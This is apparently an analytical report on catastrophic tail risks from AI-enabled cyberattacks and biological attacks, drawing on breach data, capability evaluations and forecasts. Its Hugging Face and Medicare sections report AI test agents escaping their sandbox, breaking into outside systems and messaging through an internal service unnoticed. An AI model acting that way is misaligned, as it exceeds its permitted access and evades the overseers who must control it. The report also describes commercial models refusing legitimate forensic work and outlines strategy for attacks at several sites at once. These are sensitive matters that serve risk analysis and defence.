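One reason is that engineers can restore a disabled computer, whereas death is permanent. Recovery was quick after CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty software update on 19 July 2024. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, more than 20 times as many as Code Red infected. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The company reported that 97% of its Windows installations were running again after six days and about 99% after ten. These percentages probably include machines that never crashed, so recovery was somewhat slower than they suggest. Delta Air Lines still cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and the insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

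Unlike the CrowdStrike failure, NotPetya destroyed data, and it did comparable damage while infecting far fewer machines. Backups make such damage reversible only if the attacker can't reach them. Maersk rebuilt its systems in about ten days, partly by luck. *Wired* reported that one essential database survived only in Maersk's Ghana office, which a power cut had taken offline before the attack.

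Recovery is also less likely to be overwhelmed than hospital care, because most victims employ their own technicians, so the workforce grows with the number of companies hit. But victims share outside specialists and replacement hardware. *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) argues that an attack on many regions at once could leave each without the help that usually arrives from elsewhere after a disaster. No cyberattack has yet tested this at a national scale.

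Computers run different software, which limits the number a worm can infect. Slammer infected nearly every machine it could, but these were about 0.04% of the roughly 170 million computers on the internet at the time. Software companies have also made such worms harder to write. In 2004, for example, Microsoft began turning on a firewall by default in Windows, which blocked much of the unsolicited traffic that worms relied on to search for targets at random.

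Attackers' choices limited the damage at least as much as society's response did. The Slammer worm carried no instructions to damage its hosts. Nicholas Weaver, who helped to analyse it, said in a San Diego Supercomputer Center release that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. Conficker, a worm from 2008, infected millions of computers, but its operators did little with them. Criminals want victims who can pay, spies want to stay unnoticed, and a government that releases a destructive worm may damage its own economy, as NotPetya did when it reached Russian companies. These motives have kept losses low so far, but they would not restrain an attacker who wanted the greatest possible destruction.

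In *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004), Weaver and Paxson estimated that a destructive worm aimed at common Windows services could cause $50 billion or more in direct damage in the United States. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published a scenario in 2023 in which an attack on payment systems cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. Both figures depend on assumptions about how many systems fail and for how long. Even the larger one is a financial loss spread over several years, and it would not kill a share of the population as the worst epidemics could.

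### The tail of cyber losses

Researchers have better data on stolen records than on financial losses, because many laws require companies to report data breaches. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found that the number of people affected per breach followed a power law with an alpha of about 0.7, almost the same as Marani and colleagues' value for epidemics.

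Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016) estimated the largest possible breach by fitting a power law with an abrupt upper limit to breaches from 2000 to 2015. They estimated that alpha had fallen from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. They put the maximum at about 200 million records and expected it to grow by half over the next five years. Later in 2016, Yahoo disclosed that attackers had stolen data from 500 million accounts in one breach and a billion in another, and it raised the second figure to 3 billion in 2017. The larger breach happened in 2013, so a breach 15 times the estimated maximum had already occurred when the paper appeared. Clauset and Young's possible cut-off for terrorist attacks failed in a similar way.

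*Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found less cause for alarm. A lognormal distribution described the sizes of American breaches, which had become neither larger nor more frequent over the previous decade. Corral raised the same disagreement about the shape of the tail for epidemics, and for breaches the answer depends on a few very large ones.

The number of stolen records is also a poor measure of harm. The theft of three billion accounts did much less damage than NotPetya. Romanosky (2016) estimated that a typical cyber incident cost an American company less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its yearly revenue. Companies often keep the cost of an attack secret, and there are too few of the most expensive events to fit a curve to. So there is good evidence that the number of stolen records has a heavy tail, but much weaker evidence about the tail of financial losses.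 We can infer little from either about an attack that disabled power or payments for weeks.

### What AI changes for attackers

Worms are fast because they repeat the same attack without human help. Most of the expensive attacks since NotPetya have been slower, because people had to explore each network, decide what to do next and adapt when something failed. If AI systems can do that work, attacks on well-defended organisations could approach the speed of a worm.

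*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), rates cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need, then estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year.

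Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. On the February trend, a 16-minute limit would have grown to about 40 minutes in half a year. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks, which would each take an expert at least eight hours, in every attempt. AISI can't tell from its tests whether the two models are an exception or the start of a faster trend, because the longest task takes 12 hours and few experts have been timed on the long ones. The institute also limits how much computation a model may use on each task, so the results understate what an attacker with a large budget could do. AI developers have released stronger models since May.

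AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks. Mythos Preview was the first AI system to finish one with 32 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

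These networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them. Its success rate would presumably be lower against a company whose staff are watching. But an attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Attempts against a real target would be less independent, because one failure may alert the defenders.

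The doubling time of 4.7 months describes how fast AI models improve, which determines how many people could launch a serious attack each year. It does not describe how fast damage grows during an attack. That growth rate determines how long responders have, and nobody has measured it for an AI-run attack that spreads by itself. The Slammer worm could infect only machines with one flaw, but an AI-run attack could find new flaws as it spread. It would then have more targets, which would raise both its growth rate and its maximum size.

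Attackers also face new obstacles. The most capable models need specialised hardware that few infected machines have, so an attacker would probably have to run them elsewhere. A company can cut off access to its own model, as Anthropic did in September 2025 after it found that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its model Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic said that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work and that a small number of the intrusions had succeeded. Developers cannot cut off access in this way to a model that anyone can download. Small Wars Journal claims that some Chinese models of this kind already match Mythos, though it gives no test results.

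### Less time between a flaw and an attack

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time attackers took to start using a flaw after its fix was released fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to 5 days in 2023. These averages leave out flaws that attackers used before a fix existed, which were 97 of the 138 cases in 2023. VulnCheck, another security company, reported that about 32% of the flaws it newly listed as under attack in the first half of 2025 had been used on or before the day they were publicly disclosed, up from about 24% in 2024. Much of the decline in Mandiant's averages came before AI systems could do this work well, so other causes, such as a larger criminal market for attack tools, must explain that part.

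Defenders are slower than attackers. Verizon's 2024 Data Breach Investigations Report found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that the US government lists as under attack, and that about 8% were still open after a year. If half of all vulnerable machines receive a fix every 55 days, 94% are still exposed after five days and 45% after 63. A worm that arrives after five days instead of 63 could therefore infect roughly twice as many machines and would spread about twice as fast. To cut exposure to 45% within five days, organisations would have to fix half of their machines in about four days.

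That comparison is a simplification, because Mandiant's average covers only flaws that attackers used, and most flaws are never attacked. Verizon's sample covers organisations that pay for security scans, and those that don't may be slower to fix flaws.

### Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to pass a very difficult security test and went looking for answers outside the isolated environment they were supposed to work in.

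The main intrusion lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. In a later timeline, Hugging Face said that the agents had spent about two and a half days inside its systems. It recovered about 17,600 of their actions from 9 to 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the same week that an AI system for sorting security alerts detected the break-in by connecting several signals. The company found that the attacker had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but found no tampering with the public models and data on its site. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

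OpenAI learned only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and nine days after the main intrusion began. Its monitoring had raised an alert on 19 July about a different part of the agents' activity. OpenAI told Hugging Face and announced its involvement on 21 July.

There were signs much earlier. Agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and one OpenAI team noticed within days. After an internal service failed on 4 July, a security team repaired it without learning that agents had been using it to exchange messages. The tests resumed, and the agents regained internet access by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* both stress that the behaviour emerged well before the break-in. The company had much of the evidence it needed 54 days before the alert of 19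 July, but it was spread among people who did not put it together.

### The Medicare portal

A second incident took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The dates below come from government emails and messages compiled in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and from press reports on the announcement.

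| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the website | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the website | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
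| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it went back through billions of old test and training runs. It then waited about four weeks to tell the agency. It emailed an address for tips from the public, where staff saw the message a day and a half later during a daily check, and a weekend passed before they began to test the claim. The Australian government's systems never detected the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident unacceptable, criticised OpenAI's delay and ordered an investigation that would also examine why nobody in government had noticed (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

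The harm was small. The website held combined figures on health care use, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Neither incident grew like a worm, because the agents sought particular information and did not copy themselves to new victims. But the delays would have been far too long to contain an attack that did grow. If damage doubled once a day, it would grow about 500-fold in the nine days OpenAI needed to identify its agents at Hugging Face, and an attack that went unnoticed for 83 days would reach every target it could.

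These delays may also be shorter than usual, because OpenAI had complete records of what its agents did and a reason to search them. A criminal or foreign government would have kept such records to itself. But a destructive attack is easier to notice than an agent quietly copying statistics, because it makes systems fail.

### AI on the defending side

Hugging Face also used AI agents to investigate. They worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that the company said would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because the records contained real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. It advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before an emergency. The safeguards that keep commercial models from helping attackers can thus also slow defenders' response, at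 least until AI companies find a way to recognise legitimate investigators.

AI can also find and repair flaws before anyone attacks them. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems searched real open-source software into which the organisers had inserted 63 flaws. They found 54 and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. The contest measured how quickly AI can write a fix, but in each of the four worm outbreaks a fix had already been available for a month or more.

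If AI systems find flaws much faster, the backlog of uninstalled fixes could grow, at least at first. Attackers can also learn of a flaw from its published fix. According to Small Wars Journal, a US executive order of 2 June 2026 requires the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws and decides which ones organisations should fix first. Hospitals and factories would still have to install the fixes on equipment that they can't easily switch off.

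Automatic updates remove most of that delay, and phones and web browsers already rely on them. But they also let one company's mistake, or an attacker who takes over its update system, reach every customer directly. A faulty CrowdStrike update reached 8.5 million machines in 2024, and NotPetya entered Ukraine through a software update. CrowdStrike has since begun sending updates to a small group of machines first and then to the rest in stages. With an hour's pause between stages, it would probably have caught the faulty update. But that pause would also leave most machines unprotected for the hour, and the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of its targets within ten minutes.

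## AI-assisted biological attacks

A deliberate epidemic could be worse than a natural one because an attacker can arrange its start so that the usual responses work badly. AI systems might also enable many more people to start one.

### How an attacker could weaken the response

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, is the best-known proponent of the view that the usual responses would fail. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he argued that attackers who released several new pandemic viruses in many places at once could threaten the stability of civilisation. He estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates had the skills to produce a virus once they knew which one to make. He based this on the number of virologists and related scientists trained in the United States, assuming that they made up a third of the world's total. Very few of them would want to use those skills for an attack.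 In 2022 Esvelt knew of no credible example of a virus likely to cause a new pandemic, and he did not think a catastrophe was "even especially likely".

An attack in many places at once would be much less likely to die out by luck. For a disease like SARS, an outbreak that starts from a single case has a 76% chance of dying out by luck, but ten such outbreaks have only a 6% chance of all dying out. If infections double every three days, starting with a hundred cases instead of one puts the epidemic 20 days ahead. Contact tracers would also have to contain every outbreak, and if they had a 90% chance of success in each of 20 cities, they would have only a 12% chance of succeeding in all of them.

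Esvelt writes that a deliberate epidemic would spread considerably faster than a natural one. Total cases would rise sooner, but each outbreak would still double at the same rate. So distancing that brought Rt below 1 would end a deliberate epidemic too, but only after more people had caught the disease.

Late detection could do more damage than a head start. In the talk *Screening all DNA synthesis and reliably detecting stealth pandemics*, Esvelt (2023) distinguished "Wildfire" pandemics, which spread too fast to contain, from "Stealth" pandemics, which spread widely before anyone notices, as HIV did. In the growth-and-stopping model, response can't stop an epidemic that nobody has detected. With a three-day doubling time and a stopping rate of 0.1 per day, 5% of events grow more than a thousandfold. If no response is possible for the first 20 days, 37% grow that much. The delay leaves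 the tail exponent unchanged but makes very large events about seven times as common.

Several pathogens at once would strain the responses that work against only one disease. Each pathogen would need its own test, vaccine and treatment, and the same scientists, trial sites and factories would have to supply them all. Immunity would also limit the damage less, because people who had recovered from one disease could still catch another. Suppose five unrelated diseases each infected 94% of the people still alive and killed 10% of those infected. The first would kill about 9% of the population, and all five together about 39%. Distancing, masks and closed borders, however, slow every disease that spreads through the air, so using them against five such diseases would be no more disruptive than using them against one.

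Vaccines might also fail. Esvelt expects that some attackers could make a pathogen that resists existing vaccines and drugs. Scientists would then have to develop a new vaccine while the epidemic spread. Esvelt thinks even 100 days would be too slow, because Omicron had infected a quarter of the United States and up to half of Europe within 100 days of its first sequencing. But most people considered Omicron mild, and few governments tried to stop it. People would take much more care to avoid a disease that killed one in ten, so Omicron is a poor guide to how far a deadlier epidemic would spread in 100 days.

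### What AI adds for an attacker

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted tasks that resemble parts of making a virus, using a harmless one. About half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading AI models of the time, with the developers' safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

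Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did slightly better on single tasks. Using a statistical model fitted after they saw the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. More people in the AI group than in the other group completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

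The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the steps into one project, which the participants did not have to do.

The reason AI helped so little matters for predicting what newer models can do. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. But SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. If wrong advice was a large part of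 the problem, more accurate models would help beginners more. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

AI helps beginners much more with biology tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which beginners using AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of digital biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. According to the review, people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners because they ask better questions and notice mistakes.

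Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too much on the idea that biology requires hands-on skill that nobody can learn from text. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complicated chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His success shows that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult laboratory work alone. But success in chemistry may not carry over to biology, since Aum Shinrikyo made sarin but failed with biological weapons.

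AI developers' assessments in 2026 are more worrying than the trial. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

| Anthropic model | Date in 2026 | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
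| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | Treated as reached | Not reached, but a "much less clear judgment" than before |
| Opus 5 | July | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | September | Reached | Not reached, with "some uncertainty" |

In June, Anthropic added that without its safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1 and has released Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards.

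These judgments come from the company that sells the models, and outsiders can check only the evidence it publishes. One outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, noted that Anthropic depends on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of dated from May. OpenAI has begun to test more of the practical work. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes an evaluation of how much of a laboratory procedure GPT-6.2 can carry out alone, though only in a simulation with harmless organisms.

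There is also some evidence of attempted misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). This is a different danger from beginners learning laboratory skills, because scientists already have those skills. No AI system is publicly known to have started such a project by itself, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

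### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey about the risk of human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The survey covered 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The table gives the experts' median estimates for 2028, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The last column shows the ten-year risk if the annual risk stayed the same.

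| Scenario | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| Same, with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% | 4% |

The safeguards are measures to stop users from getting around a model's restrictions, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. The experts expected the safeguards to remove about 90% of the added risk, but they had little evidence for this, since nobody has observed such an attack.

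Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By the experts' own estimates, the annual risk should then have been closer to 1.5% than 0.3%. Yet Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that when the institute later surveyed 77 people about the Hong trial, their median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. The two groups were different, and the second survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, the gap suggests either that forecasters give a test result less weight once it has happened, or that the first group had overestimated how much the test mattered.

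The second group had also overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. Its median forecaster predicted that 27% of the participants with AI would complete the core tasks, more than five times the actual share. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median estimate fell to 0.2%. If a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%. Forecasters therefore see beginners' lack of laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles to a large epidemic.

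These estimates give the chance that an epidemic kills more than 100,000 people, but not how much higher the toll might go. They also include laboratory accidents. If such epidemics followed the historical curve, with an alpha of 0.71, about one in 135 would kill more than 100 million people. At an annual risk of 0.3%, that would be one epidemic of that size about every 45,000 years. If attackers could weaken the response enough to lower alpha to 0.4, there would be one about every 5,300 years. That change in alpha affects the frequency more than the fivefold difference between 0.3% and 1.5% does, but nobody has data to estimate alpha for deliberate epidemics.

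### Could an epidemic kill everyone?

*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by a RAND researcher, describes the team's 2025 study of whether an AI system trying to kill everyone could do so with nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. The team did not rule out extinction but thought it would be extremely hard to bring about. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive. The researchers also expected communities to isolate themselves when they saw what was happening, and an attacker would then have to reach every one of them.

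This argument supports truncation only at the very top of the distribution. A cap just below the whole population would make almost no difference to the average death toll, but it would determine whether humanity survived. Isolation also requires warning. American Samoa kept influenza out in 1918 because people there knew it was coming, but a disease that spread unnoticed for years could reach remote communities before they had any reason to close themselves off. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, forecasters in a 2022 tournament considered a biological catastrophe less likely than one caused by AI or nuclear weapons, but they were guessing about events without precedent.

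Isolation would help least against a threat that lived in soil, water and wild animals. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, 38 scientists warned about one such possible threat (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from only one form and its proteins from only one form. A bacterium made entirely of the opposite forms would be mirror life. Nobody can make one yet, and the scientists thought doing so was at least a decade away.

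Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to recognise mirror bacteria. Viruses and other microbes that kill ordinary bacteria might not harm mirror bacteria either. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Several protections against ordinary epidemics would then fail together. People might not become immune, so the bacteria would not run out of people to infect, and avoiding other people would not help against infection from the environment. Mirror antibiotics could protect some patients, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems with them.

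Most members of the group were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. The scale of the danger remains uncertain. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) pointed to parts of the immune system that depend less on molecular handedness and might still respond, including one pathway of complement, a group of blood proteins. It is also unclear whether the cells that swallow and kill bacteria could do the same to mirror bacteria. Scientists can study some of these questions safely with mirror molecules, without making a living cell.

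The response to mirror life began long before the threat existed. Researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create it unless research showed convincingly that the risks were not severe. Projects with related goals in China and Europe have been scaled back or abandoned, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, although chemists continue to make larger mirror molecules for use in medicines. Some of the signatories argue in Think Global Health that restraint by scientists is not enough, because a determined attacker would be hard to stop once the technology was feasible. Prevention matters more for mirror life than for ordinary diseases because there may be no effective response afterwards.

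### Detecting an attack sooner

Esvelt proposes finding new pathogens by sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and other travel hubs. Computers would look for any sequence that became exponentially more common, even if nobody recognised it. He estimated that covering all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic worldwide network would cost tens of millions. AI could help interpret the data. Radical Numerics, an American start-up, says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. Harvard's Belfer Center has recommended an AI system for early outbreak detection.

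Sewage monitoring gave a modest early warning of COVID-19. In New Haven in the spring of 2020, Peccia and colleagues found that the amount of virus in sewage sludge rose 6 to 8 days before reported test results and 1 to 4 days before hospital admissions. When they counted tests by the day of sampling, the lead over tests was at most two days, so most of the gain came from avoiding slow reporting. If infections double every three days, a response that starts a week earlier would begin with about one-fifth as many people infected.

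For a disease that spreads silently, the gain could be months or years. But the New Haven team knew which virus to look for, and untargeted sequencing is much less sensitive. No such system seems to have discovered a new human epidemic before doctors did. Officials would also have to act on an unfamiliar sequence before anyone was visibly ill, which could be harder than finding it.

### Designing vaccines and antibodies faster

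AI can speed up the design of medicines, but design took only two of the 326 days before the first authorization of a COVID-19 vaccine, so instant design would have saved less than 1% of the time. The 2026 Bundibugyo vaccine did not reach its efficacy trial any faster, despite much better AI. Better design could help more against pathogens such as HIV, for which every vaccine design so far has failed.

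Antibodies, proteins that block a pathogen, show a similar pattern. In 2025 the American company Chai Discovery reported that its AI model had produced antibodies that bound to half of 52 targets in about two weeks, with at most 20 designs tested for each. These are the company's own results, and an antibody that binds to a virus does not always protect patients. In 2020, without such tools, Eli Lilly and its partner AbCellera took about three months to go from a recovered patient's blood sample to the first injection in a volunteer. American regulators authorized the antibody a little over five months later. In April 2021 they withdrew permission to use it alone because new variants resisted it. Against a pathogen that changes quickly, fast redesign would be valuable only if regulators accepted much shorter trials for each new version.

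The United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in late 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra also expects AI to speed up the discovery of treatments. Neither source reports that AI has shortened the time it takes to get trial results, build factories or deliver doses.

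### Defences that work against unknown diseases

Masks and clean air work without a diagnosis, so an attacker can't evade them by choosing an unfamiliar airborne pathogen. Esvelt would give highly protective respirators to the workers who supply food, water, energy, policing, health care and critical goods, who make up just over 10% of the American population. In the earlier model, in which everyone else avoids all contact, Rt among a tenth of the population is R0 × 0.1, or 0.3 for an R0 of 3. The disease would then die out even without respirators, and their main purpose would be to persuade workers to keep coming to work. In reality, essential workers meet each other and their families more often than the model assumes, so respirators would also prevent infections.

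Ordinary masks have had much smaller effects. In a large randomized trial in Bangladeshi villages, Abaluck and colleagues (2022) raised the share of people who wore masks properly from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic COVID-19 confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9%. The trial measured the effect of promoting masks when most people still went without them, so it provides little evidence about what good respirators could do for people frightened enough to wear them all day.

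Germicidal light could clean the air without people having to remember to do anything. Esvelt recommends a short wavelength of ultraviolet light that kills viruses and bacteria but hardly penetrates human skin or eyes. According to the studies he cites, a dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre kills about 90% of them. He reports a guideline limit for skin of 478 millijoules per square centimetre a day. A lamp that spread this limit evenly over eight hours would need one to two minutes to deliver the dose that kills 90%. Esvelt's claim that overhead lamps could do this in seconds therefore depends on regulators accepting higher limits, which he thinks further safety studies would justify.

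An older type of ultraviolet light had a large effect in some schools. Wells, Wells and Wilder found that during a 1941 measles epidemic in Philadelphia, 13% of susceptible pupils caught the disease in schools with the lamps, compared with 54% in schools without them. Later trials elsewhere found little benefit, probably because children also infected each other on school buses and at home. To stop a disease with an R0 of 3, clean air would have to prevent two thirds of all transmission, including transmission at home.

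Works in Progress' *Pandemic prevention as fire fighting* compares pandemics to the fires that repeatedly burned down parts of American cities, which also started small and grew exponentially. Cities eventually limited these fires partly with building rules and sprinklers that work whatever caused the fire. Clean indoor air could similarly slow an epidemic from the first case, before anyone detects it, which would give every other response more time. But most buildings don't have the equipment, and installing it during an epidemic would take too long.

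## Whether society can adapt before dangerous AI capabilities spread

Clean-air equipment and masks help only if people install or stockpile them before an attack. Defenders get some notice of dangerous AI capabilities, because these usually appear first in a few models that their developers control, and only later in models that anyone can download. Defenders' chances therefore depend on how long this interval lasts and how much they can do in it.

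### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides measures against harm from AI into two groups. The first changes which capabilities developers build or who can use them, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The second, adaptation, reduces the harm that results from a given level of capabilities and spread. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and building flood defences.

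They expect restrictions on models to become less reliable, because matching a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more groups can build such models, and some will release them without safeguards. Restrictions also block useful work, since a model with no virology knowledge can't help people who study viruses to cure disease.

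Society can adapt to dangerous AI capabilities at three points. If a terrorist group wanted to use AI to attack a region's power grid, for example, society could try to prevent the group from using AI this way, stop the attack from succeeding, or keep its consequences from spreading.

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier. Governments can agree to prosecute such attackers across borders, and grid operators can watch their networks for intruders.
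- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. Operators can use AI to find and fix flaws, and can share information about attacks on one another.
- Remedy limits the consequences. Hospitals can keep backup power, and engineers can rehearse restarting the grid.

In the growth-and-stopping model, avoidance reduces the number of attacks, defence reduces their growth rate or the number of targets, and remedy raises the stopping rate or reduces the toll. All three make extreme damage less likely, but putting an upper limit on it would take something stronger, such as equipment that people can run by hand when the computers fail. Small Wars Journal recommends such fallback procedures and suggests that the operators of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline that hackers disrupted in 2021, had not planned properly for a manual shutdown and restart.

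Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle. People identify and assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out, and measure whether it worked. The results inform the next assessment. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep this cycle going.

Society has adapted slowly to past dangers. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, uses the example of road deaths, which rose with the number of vehicles until about 1970 and then fell even as that number kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed enforcement and changing attitudes to drink-driving all contributed to the fall. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They also warn that some harm from AI could become irreversible before a response is ready.

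### How long the window lasts

AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". It corresponds to the adaptation window, the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that governments can't keep a fixed level of capability from spreading indefinitely. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A permanent ban would therefore require monitoring more and more people.

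To lengthen the window, she suggests that developers could keep new capabilities private for a limited time and that researchers could forecast dangerous capabilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner.

Researchers estimate the window by finding the older closed model that a new open-weight model matches, then counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses an index that combines many tests of general ability. Britain's AI Security Institute measures cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several more estimates.

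| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The table shows no clear trend. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed, but Epoch AI's later estimate is near the top of AISI's range, and the gap Epoch AI measured in general ability widened slightly.

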